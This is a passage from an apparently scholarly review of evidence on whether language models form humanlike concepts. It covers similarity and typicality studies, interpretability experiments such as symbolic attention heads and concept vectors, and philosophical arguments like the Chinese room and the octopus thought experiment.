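A model's ratings can match people's on each feature even if the model doesn't relate words to each other as people do. For example, people may rate pasta and roses equally high for smell, but pasta is still more like noodles than like roses. So Xu and colleagues also measured the distance between every pair of words, using all the features in a domain together. The two OpenAI models matched people only slightly less well on sensory features than on non-sensory ones, but much less well on movement. The Google models matched people much less well on both sensory features and movement than on non-sensory features.

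Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about how they move than about what they perceive, which would leave a model less to learn from. They also suggest that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. The study can't separate these explanations. It does show that text contains a lot of information about sensory experience. This fits evidence Xu and colleagues cite that people born blind represent colour concepts much as sighted people do.

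The ratings, however, are the models' estimates of human experience. When the researchers asked the models how much they experienced a word through the senses, the replies stated that the models had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. A high score therefore shows that a model can predict what people say about smelling flowers, which someone with no sense of smell could also learn to do. Whether a model needs sensory contact with flowers for its word "flower" to refer to them is a separate question.

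### Does training on images close the gap?

OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini learned from images as well as text, whereas their predecessors, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, learned from text alone. If images help, the newer models should improve most on features connected with sight. Xu and colleagues used the human ratings to measure each feature's connection with sight, which is strong for how easily people can picture a word and close to zero for taste. This connection accounted for 70% of the variation across features in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. According to the study's 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, the correlation with people's visual ratings rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4.

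This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images. For Gemini and PaLM 2, the connection with sight accounted for only 26% of the variation, and Gemini still didn't reach the human standard on any sensory feature. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4, which they take as support for their conclusion that models do poorly on sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so its result counts against the idea that training on images explains GPT-4's lead. Better training on text may bring much of the same improvement.

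The models in both of these large studies are now old, but the gap hasn't disappeared. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts, often mentioning sensations, feelings and social situations. All 21 models in the study, including leading ones from 2026, drew on such experience very differently from people. Yet the researchers found internal features related to these kinds of experience in Google's Gemma models, which suggests that models may represent such properties without mentioning them when people would.

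Researchers could also train a model directly on human choices, as Du and colleagues proposed. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) takes this approach, using dimensions derived from people's behaviour. Such training might make a model easier to work with, but its similarity judgements would then be poor evidence that it had acquired humanlike concepts in any other way, much as practice on millions of grid puzzles would weaken the evidence from ARC.

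### Robins, penguins and compression

Since the 1970s, psychologists have known that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. People consider an orange a more typical fruit than a squash, for example. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic studies of this effect, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared the data from these studies with the embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words) of more than 40 models. This required access to the models' internals, so the study leaves out recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

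The researchers first used a program to group words with similar embeddings, then compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they report an average of about 0.45 for the models' input layers and 0.55 for their best layers. They conclude that models broadly share human categories. But a table in the same paper gives much lower scores for the input layers: 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT, one of the best models, and less than 0.04 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These scores are hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45.

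They then tested typicality by checking, for example, whether the embedding of "bird" is closer to that of "robin" than to that of "penguin". For most modern language models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. Word2Vec, a simple method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did better, at 0.35 to 0.44.

Shani and colleagues infer that language models miss the internal structure of human categories. But Word2Vec probably doesn't have a better concept of a bird than Llama does. More plausibly, Word2Vec stores everything it has learned about a word in one place, while a large model spreads it over many layers and uses it only when a question requires it. The study did not ask the models which bird was more typical. Du and colleagues found that the way similarity is measured can matter a great deal. Similarities based on odd-one-out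 choices by Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images, had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, compared with 0.42 for distances between its internal image features. But for a text-only Llama model, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

The study's most striking claim is that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do. Any set of categories involves a trade-off. A few large groups are simple but lump unlike things together, while many small groups preserve differences but simplify little. Shani and colleagues score a set of groups $C$ for items $X$ as follows, with lower scores being better:

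$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{e_i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c \rVert^2$$

$$I(X;C) = \log_2 |X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}|c|\log_2 |c|$$

The first term, $I(X;C)$, measures in bits how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. The second term is the spread, the average squared distance between an item's embedding $e_i$ and the centre of its group, $\bar{e}_c$. The weight $\beta$, which the researchers set to 1, controls the balance between the two terms.

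Suppose embeddings are positions on a line, with "robin" at 0, "sparrow" at 1, "chair" at 4 and "table" at 5.

| Groups | Bits | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Robin and sparrow; chair and table | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin and chair; sparrow and table | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Each on its own | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Sorting the words into birds and furniture gives the best score. Shani and colleagues applied the measure to the classic data and found that groups made from the models' embeddings scored better than the human categories, whatever the number of groups. They conclude that models are biased towards statistical compression, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because these are richer and more flexible.

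### Is efficiency the right yardstick?

The comparison favours the models because the program that made their groups works by reducing the spread, which is the second half of the score. Human categories weren't chosen that way, so they would probably score worse even if people's concepts were perfectly efficient by some other measure of distance. The paper doesn't make clear which embeddings it used to measure the spread of the human categories. If they came from a language model, the result mainly shows that human categories fit that model's distances less well than groups designed to fit them. Setting $\beta$ to 1 also treats one unit of squared distance as worth one bit, a rate that nothing about human thought determines.

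A deeper problem is that efficiency depends on what the categories are for. In the theory that Shani and colleagues adapted, a good compression keeps information about something else that matters, such as which colour a speaker has in mind. They had no such purpose to measure against, so they used closeness in the embeddings instead. Other researchers who do specify a purpose have found human categories efficient, for example in how languages name colours. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) argue that humanlike categories can emerge in language models through the same principle of efficiency that shapes human ones, although some leading models produce simpler systems.

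The classification of whales shows why a category's purpose matters. Grouping whales with mammals instead of fish puts animals that look and live very differently in one category, which increases the spread within it by many measures. But it also lets people predict that whales breathe air and nurse their young. A measure based only on spread would rate this grouping as worse because it leaves out that benefit.

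Shani and colleagues also found that, across 13 models, efficiency had no reliable relation to scores on a standard test of knowledge. They take this as a sign that compression isn't what makes a system capable. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* (Conklin et al., 2026) reports that how well a model compresses does predict its performance on many tests. The two studies measure compression differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. Shani and colleagues call their own measure "one lens among many", and it seems a poor basis for saying that human concepts are inefficient.

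### What agreement about similarity leaves open

The agreement that Du and colleagues found is real evidence that models group things in humanlike ways. The questions have no right answers, so a model can't score well by learning the expected ones, and a single superficial cue probably wouldn't reproduce dozens of human dimensions. Text evidently carries much of the structure of everyday concepts, and models learn it without anyone teaching it to them.

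AI systems can rate individual items much as people do yet relate those items to one another differently. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' ratings of phrases matched people's fairly well, but their pattern of similarities between phrases matched much less well.

Even if a system judged similarity exactly as people do, it might not apply concepts as they do. Two people could agree that a mug is more like a cup than a bowl is, and agree about every other trio of dishes, yet disagree about whether a wide cup without a handle is still a cup. Similarity judgments also don't show what someone infers from a category, such as whether a newly discovered bird is likely to lay eggs. Matching people's similarity judgments may help a system learn human values, but we still wouldn't know how it would apply those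 values to new cases.

These studies also cover only some kinds of concept. The 1,854 objects are things one can photograph, and people often compare them by colour, shape or use. But analogies depend on relations, so a model could closely match people's judgements of objects such as pugs and ladles and still fail to identify what a bridge over a river has in common with a bridge between generations. Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by teaching people and models a made-up word from three examples, then testing whether the similarities they report predict which new things they apply the word to.

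## What do the internal workings of models show about abstraction?

A network can answer every question on a test correctly by following a general rule or by storing many special cases. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate the second possibility with Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined. It seems intelligent only because it looks up every reply in a huge table. Even a varied test can't rule out a more sophisticated collection of special cases. A network's internal workings can provide better evidence, and they are unusually easy to study because researchers who have a model's parameters can record every number it computes, change any of them, and run it again.

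### Reading the activity and changing it

For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a list of numbers, and each layer of the model updates those numbers. Much of the research concerns attention heads, small components of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

In probing, researchers record these numbers in many cases and train a simple classifier to tell the cases apart. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) probed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B as it read pairs of short stories. Some pairs were analogous, while others mainly shared nouns. In the middle layers, the classifier told the two kinds apart 82.9% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

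A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Similarly, the grouping of grid puzzles by action in ConceptARC-100 doesn't show that the model uses that grouping.

In an intervention, researchers change a model's internal activity and check how the output changes. They can switch off a component, copy in its activity from another prompt (patching), or add numbers that push the model towards a particular answer (steering). If the output changes as predicted, the activity has a causal role, so interventions give stronger evidence than probes. But interventions can also mislead. Strong enough steering may produce behaviour that never occurs normally, and when researchers switch off one component, another may take over its function.

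### How a model continues A B A

The most detailed account of an abstract rule at work inside a language model comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Meta's Llama 3 70B sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. An ABA problem might look like this:

- cat dog cat
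- sun pen sun
- map box ?

The answer is "map". The researchers chose the words at random, so associations between them don't help. Psychologists have used patterns like these to argue that people, including seven-month-old infants, process symbols. After two examples, Llama got 95% of the problems right.

Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of attention heads. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the last word of each example with the words before it. They pass on the position of the match and largely leave out the word itself, so "cat" and "sun" are both marked as A. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use these marks to predict that the next item will be another A. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" fetch the word that corresponds to A in the unfinished line, and the model answers "map".

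To check that the first two groups carry variables rather than words, the researchers used pairs of prompts like these, shown here with one example each:

| Rule | Example | Unfinished line | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cat dog cat | map box | map |
| ABB | dog cat cat | box map | map |

In both prompts, the example ends in "cat" and the right answer is "map". The researchers copied the heads' activity from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the activity at "cat" represented only the word, copying it would change nothing. If it represented the variable, the model should switch to the ABB rule and favour "box", which is wrong for both original prompts. They measured the effect as

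$$s = \big(f(c^*)[\text{box}] - f(c^*)[\text{map}]\big) - \big(f(c)[\text{box}] - f(c)[\text{map}]\big)$$

where $f(c)[w]$ is the score that the model gives to word $w$ after the ABA prompt $c$, and $c^*$ is the same prompt with the copied activity. A positive $s$ means that the copying pushed the model towards "box".

A few early heads had this effect at the last word of each example, and a few middle heads had it at the end of the prompt. The researchers also used pairs in which the rule stayed the same but the two words in the unfinished line swapped places. For these pairs, the later heads mattered, as expected if they fetch the word itself.

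They then switched off the highest-scoring heads one after another, and the probability of the right answer fell rapidly to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get such a drop.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that Llama solves the problems by matching memorised text. The evidence is narrow, though, because each set of interventions used about 20 prompts, and the patching experiments included only prompts that the model had answered correctly. The variables also weren't perfectly abstract, since the first two groups of heads still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues point out that human reasoning also depends partly on the content of the problem.

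Both rules depend only on whether two items are the same, which was also the easy case for GPT-4 in the tests with unfamiliar symbols.

### When does a network learn the rule?

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB problems. To test whether a network used variables, they swapped its average activity for A with its average activity for B at the last word of the example. The "flip rate" is how often this swap made the network give the opposite rule's answer.

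The flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. The networks with 100 tokens still solved new problems, so they had found a method without variables of this kind. Training them on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate to 95%. Continuing to train a network long after it was getting the answers right also raised the rate sharply.

In a further test, Li and Webb trained networks on problems where half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, then reversed the roles. Networks with 100 tokens did well until the reversal and then failed, while those with a much larger vocabulary solved the reversed problems too, a difference that ordinary test scores would not have shown.

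Li and Webb conclude that variety in the training data matters more than the network's design, since even a simple network without attention heads developed the same signs of using variables. But their networks reproduced only the first of Llama's three stages and applied the rule to the unfinished line differently, so they are an incomplete model of Llama.

If the conclusion carries over to large models, it would help explain the letter-string failures. Text contains examples of sameness involving many different words, but it almost always gives the letters of the alphabet in their usual order. Training on text would therefore favor learning a general relation for "same" much more than for "next".

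### Concepts that survive a change of format

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* provides more direct evidence about "next". The researchers gave Llama 3.1 models antonyms, categories and other relations in several formats, such as English word pairs, French word pairs and multiple-choice questions. They looked for attention heads whose activity was similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. They then added up the activity of the heads that did this best to get what they call a concept vector.

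They scored each head by how well its pattern of similarities between prompts correlated with an ideal pattern, in which prompts are similar if they share a concept. The best head scored 0.75 for verbal concepts such as antonym and category, but no head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next". The activity instead grouped these problems by format, separating familiar lists such as the days of the week from rows of letters or words in which the model had to find the item beside an asterisk.

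The larger Llama model nevertheless got 98% of the familiar-list problems right and 62% of the others, so it could often find the next item even though the researchers detected no shared representation of "next". They acknowledge that their method detects only simple, linear representations. The comparison may also be too strict, since recalling that Tuesday follows Monday and copying the word beside an asterisk are quite different tasks, much less alike than finding antonyms in English and French.

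A representation of a concept that stays stable when the format changes doesn't necessarily produce the model's answers. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared concept vectors with function vectors, which come from the attention heads that have the largest causal effect on the answer. To find those heads, they scrambled the examples in a prompt, copied in each head's activity from intact prompts, and measured how much the copying raised the probability of the right answer. Across seven relations and four models, the two kinds of vector came from largely different heads, with at most four in common among the top 20 for each.

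One experiment shows the difference. A prompt mixed examples of English antonyms with examples of translation into French and then asked about "salty". Llama favoured translation, giving the beginning of the French word *salé* a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The researchers then added a vector for "antonym" extracted from other prompts. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

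| Format of the other prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French word pairs | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from French prompts pushed Llama towards the French words for sweet, *sucré* and *doux*. The one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards the opening bracket of an answer such as "(d)". Only the concept vector represented the idea of an opposite without the format of the prompts it came from.

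But the concept vector had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of antonyms. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the attention heads behind the vector may detect a concept that other heads then act on, in which case the abstract concept contributes to ordinary answers. They also suggest that these heads may instead be a backup that normally plays little part. Their experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

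This also bears on the ABA mechanism, because Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads were essentially the heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two measures. They also used the same prompt layout throughout, so the middle stage of the mechanism may still depend on that layout, even though it is unaffected by most differences between words.

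### Having a relation and applying it

Lee and colleagues studied why models fail at analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They kept only analogies for which the model knew who wrote both books and couldn't get the answer from "*1984* is to" alone. They then inserted the model's internal activity into a separate prompt that made the model describe it in words. The activity contained information about Austen and *1984* whether or not the model had answered correctly, but the relation "author of" showed up much less often when it had answered incorrectly.

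The researchers first replaced the opening pair with one from an analogy that the model had solved, such as another book and its author. This corrected 32% to 38% of the failures, depending on the model. For the remaining failures, they copied the model's activity at "Jane Austen" to the word "as", which corrected another 26% to 38%. This copying adds no new information to the prompt, so in these cases the relation seems to have been available but not to have reached the place where it was needed.

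The second range is probably somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best. Even with both repairs, between 38% and 50% of the failures remained. Still, the result shows how a model can represent a relation without applying it, as some models did with rhyme schemes. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually find it fairly easy to apply a relation once they have noticed it.

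These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which had to answer immediately. A reasoning model can write "the relation is author of" and refer back to it, which might avoid the problem. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a reasoning model.

### A board inside the network, and a missing law

A world model is an internal representation of the situation that the data describe. The best-known evidence for one comes from Othello-GPT, a small network first described in 2022. Researchers trained it on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. A probe could still read the positions of the pieces from the network's activity. When the researchers altered this internal representation of the board, the network's predictions changed to fit the new position.

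Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, doubt that being able to read a board from a network's activity shows that the network has learned the board in a useful way. Many different descriptions of a position may be readable from the same activity, and probing doesn't reveal which of them the network uses. So they tested how networks learn new tasks, giving each board a random label, 0 or 1, and training a network briefly on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and should usually give different answers when the positions differ.

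After training on millions of Othello games, a network of the same general type as language models scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. An identical network not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training made the network no better at the first task and worse at the second. Four other types of network improved at the first task after training, but they also got worse at the second.

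The networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong place, but the resulting board usually allowed the correct legal moves. This doesn't contradict the Othello-GPT result. A network can represent enough of the board to predict the next move, and use that information to predict it, but predicting the next move doesn't require keeping details that don't affect the prediction.

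The same researchers trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it briefly to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and $r$ is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. When the researchers used a program to find a formula that fit them, it produced a different one for each of five sets of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. They conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb instead of one law.

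The test of the formula is somewhat unfair. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the network had little chance to learn a quantity that the formula requires. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with a program that recovered Newton's law, but they gave that program the masses. Still, a planet's mass stays the same throughout its orbit, so a network that had learned the law should at least have got the effect of distance right. The network evidently did not need to learn Newton's law to predict orbits accurately, just as Kepler could describe them without it.

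### Features shared across languages

Large language models represent far more things than they have units, so a single unit usually contributes to many representations. To separate these representations, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activity from a few active components at a time. These components, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, though researchers still debate how reliably the method finds the features the model actually uses.

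As Beckmann and Queloz recount, Anthropic used this method in 2024 to find millions of features in its Claude 3 Sonnet model. One became active when text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages, when text described the bridge without naming it, and when the model received a picture of it. The feature was most active only when the bridge was present, so it didn't just represent bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed its activity at ten times its normal maximum, Claude kept returning to the bridge in conversation and, when asked about its own physical form, said it was the bridge.

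Research on other models also suggests that some representations are shared across languages. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work showing that newer generations of models share a larger proportion of their units between languages. Switching off these shared units damages a model more than switching off units that serve a single language.

Anthropic researchers have more recently studied which representations a model can use flexibly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compare Claude with a neuroscientific theory of the brain, in which most activity is automatic and a small part is available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They built a tool, the Jacobian lens, to look for something similar in Claude. As Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*,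 the lens measures the average effect of the model's internal activity on its later output across many contexts, which identifies concepts the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations the J-space.

*A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a summary of the findings, reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, for example, Claude can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers kept Claude from using the J-space, it reportedly still conversed normally but lost its more demanding abilities.

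The France example is close to what people usually mean by having a concept, since Claude uses one representation for many purposes. The blocking result would mean that fluent conversation is poor evidence of such concepts, because Claude could still converse without the J-space. The comparison with the brain is about how Claude uses information and doesn't show whether Claude is conscious.

Anthropic studied its own models in both projects, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude without access to its internal activity. The company did publish *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, whose invited contributors include Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they exchanged several rounds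 of questions with one of the study's researchers, and that the study changed partly in response. This scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* provides a limited one by reproducing a small example on an open model.

### Are these grades of understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz propose that mechanisms like these amount to understanding, which they define as grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three grades. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature unites the many ways a thing can appear, as the bridge feature does. It has "state-of-the-world" understanding when it connects features to represent facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding when a compact mechanism replaces a collection of memorised facts.

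Drawing on other philosophers, they count a feature that correlates with a thing as a concept only if it helps cause the model's behaviour towards that thing and helps explain why the behaviour succeeds. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment clearly shows that the feature meets the first condition, but it is weaker evidence for the second, because forcing the feature to ten times its maximum made Claude say something false. Switching the feature off and checking whether Claude could still answer questions about the bridge would be a better test of whether the feature normally contributes to right answers.

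The three grades help sort the other findings. Llama's representation of antonyms largely has the unity that the first grade requires, though its role in producing answers is uncertain. Researchers found no such representation of "next". Othello-GPT tracked the changing board position, but later results suggest that similar networks track only part of it. The ABA mechanism looks like principled understanding of one very simple rule. The orbit network was accurate but didn't learn the principle that explains orbits.

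The evidence fits separate kinds of understanding better than a hierarchy in which each builds on the one below. Li and Webb's networks learned a general rule about meaningless tokens without representing any facts about the world. The networks arguably had concepts of A and B, but these are much thinner than the concept of a bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model's more general mechanisms work alongside memorised text and rules of thumb, a mixture they see as a difference between models and people. Finding a general mechanism in a model therefore doesn't show that the mechanism produced any particular answer. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Llama sometimes represented the right concept and still gave the wrong word. To call an answer a sign of understanding in Beckmann and Queloz's sense, researchers would have to show which mechanism produced it, and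 so far they have done this only for very simple tasks.

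## Can a system learn meaning from the patterns of text alone?

Some philosophers and linguists think that no mechanism, however general, that a model learns from text could amount to understanding. Text contains words but not the things and purposes the words are about, so on this view a model has nothing from which to learn what the words mean. The two best-known arguments against machine understanding are thought experiments, one about a man in a room and the other about an octopus.

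### The Chinese room

The older argument, from Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), predates language models by decades. Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives badly burned, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include that detail. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

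The philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shape. People pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are stories and questions, or that the ones he returns are answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

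In his Chinese room argument, Searle claims that a program only manipulates symbols according to their form, and that a person could carry out any program by hand without learning what the symbols mean. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. This assumes that if the man in the room who follows the program doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does either. Critics answered that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system might understand. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

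That reply assumes he would notice any understanding that took place inside him. To follow a language model's rules, he would have to do billions of multiplications for every word, and someone doing them one at a time could not tell what they achieved together. Searle also says that the part of him handling Chinese would know only which squiggles follow which, not that a symbol refers to hamburgers. But the dispute is about whether rules good enough to answer any question about hamburgers amount to knowing about hamburgers.

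Searle's Chinese room argument also applies to systems that take in more than text. He considers a robot with a camera and arms, and says that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols. If he is right, a camera wouldn't help a computer understand, so the argument can't show that learning from text is worse than learning from experience. Searle thinks a machine could understand, since he regards the brain as a machine, but he doesn't think running the right program would be enough.

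### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made an argument specifically about learning from text. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people use expressions. Understanding "Open the window!" means working out what the speaker wants done. Bender and Koller distinguish this intent from the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same whoever uses it, and argue that a system trained only on form can learn neither.

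In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus can manage small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus can't help.

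The argument assumes that meaning connects forms to things outside language and that the octopus has access only to forms. The conclusion that the octopus can't learn meaning also requires that the forms carry too little information about the speakers' intents. Bender and Koller call the messages a "projection" of those intents and say that reconstructing the intents from the messages alone is hopeless. But a projection can preserve some information, and the story doesn't establish how much this one loses.

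They also point out that children don't learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television, for example, didn't learn German from it. But television shows things as well as naming them, so this example suggests that children need interaction with other people, which isn't quite the same as needing to see what words refer to. The example is also weak evidence about a learner that can take in far more language than any child hears.

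### What a program's text reveals

Programming languages offer a cleaner test because there is less dispute about what their expressions mean. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub without seeing what any of it does. They argue that the model couldn't run a program, because code doesn't include instructions for executing it.

Colleagues objected that code often includes tests, as in these two lines of Python:

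```python
x = 3
assert x == 3
```

The second line checks that `x` equals 3. Programmers usually write checks that succeed, so a system that saw enough of them could work out what the first line does. Bender and Koller accept this but reply that the learner's developers would have to equip it to recognise and interpret tests, which would give it partial grounding (some connection to what the code is about). But if a line stating that two expressions have the same value provides partial grounding, so should English sentences such as "A vixen is a female fox", which are common on the web.

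Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a system could learn from such statements in principle. They replaced text with an ideal source, called an oracle, which a system can ask whether two expressions $e$ and $e'$ have the same value in a context $\kappa$, meaning the code around them:

$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!]_L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

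The double brackets stand for the value of an expression in language $L$. To pass, a system must ask a finite number of questions and build a representation of each expression. These representations alone must be enough to tell which expressions are equal in any context.

The first result is that a system can always pass if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as `2+2` does in arithmetic. The system goes through all possible strings, shortest first, and represents each expression by the first string that has the same value. For example, it represents both `2+2` and `1+3` by `4`.

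The second result concerns languages in which the same expression can have different values in different contexts. Consider this program:

```python
def leq():
    return 1000 < M
print(leq())
```

`M` is a fixed number that the system isn't given and that may be infinite. Other programs in the language differ only in having another number in place of 1000. Suppose the system queries whether `leq()` equals `True` when that number is 1, 10 and 1000, and the answer is yes each time. `M` could be infinite, but it could also be 1001, in which case `leq()` becomes `False` once the number reaches 1001. However many such queries the system makes, some finite `M` will fit all the yes answers but make `leq()` `False` for a larger number. So no system can pass for every possible `M`.

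Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions don't always carry enough information for a system to emulate understanding. They expect natural language to be even harder, but say they have proved nothing about it. Their oracle is more helpful than real text, because it answers any question and never makes a mistake. But their standard allows no errors in any context, however large the numbers. With an upper limit on the numbers, the system could find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million.

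It also isn't clear that the result is specific to text. Someone who ran these programs without being able to look up `M` would see `True` or `False` each time, the same thing the oracle reveals, so they couldn't rule out a larger `M` either. The difficulty comes from having finitely many examples of a rule that covers infinitely many cases, and people who learn from experience face it too.

### Meaning as a place in a web of inferences

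Bender and Koller's argument depends on defining meaning as a link to something outside language. Conceptual role semantics instead holds that a representation's meaning is its role in a thinker's mental life, including perception, reasoning and decisions (Block, 1997, *Semantics, Conceptual Role*). For example, physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by using them to solve problems, because nobody can define these words without using others from the same group.

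The theory works especially well for logical words. In a 1987 paper reproduced in part in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman describes what would make a concept mean "and" if reasoning alone fixed its meaning. The concept must combine two thoughts, P and Q, into a third. Someone who accepts P and Q must find that the third obviously follows, and someone who accepts the third must find that P and Q each obviously follow.

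Block points out that the theory supports the systems reply to Searle. The man in the room corresponds to a computer's central processor, and understanding would depend on how all the parts work together. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, goes further, arguing that symbol manipulation can be enough for meaning because an expression's meaning is its role in the whole system of expressions.

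In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) applied the theory to language models. They argue that reference, the relation between a word and the thing it is about, can't be what gives words their meaning in general. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything that could be one, such as a stamp made of clear glass or, in a society of intelligent ants, a pheromone. A stamp is roughly something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have the letter delivered. The word's meaning therefore depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery", so when credit cards came along, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

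According to Piantadosi and Hill, text contains evidence of these relations because people's concepts produced the text. They compare learning concepts from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's motion. But the network trained on simulated solar systems, described earlier, predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity. Similarly, a model may predict text well without learning a concept, even if the text contains enough information about it.

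They don't claim that models have every part of human meaning. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and accept that the octopus lacks some of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like. They say we can tell which roles a model has learned only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training data.

### How text could teach the role of "vixen"

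The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* uses "vixen" as a simplified example. On this account, having the concept means being ready to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal.

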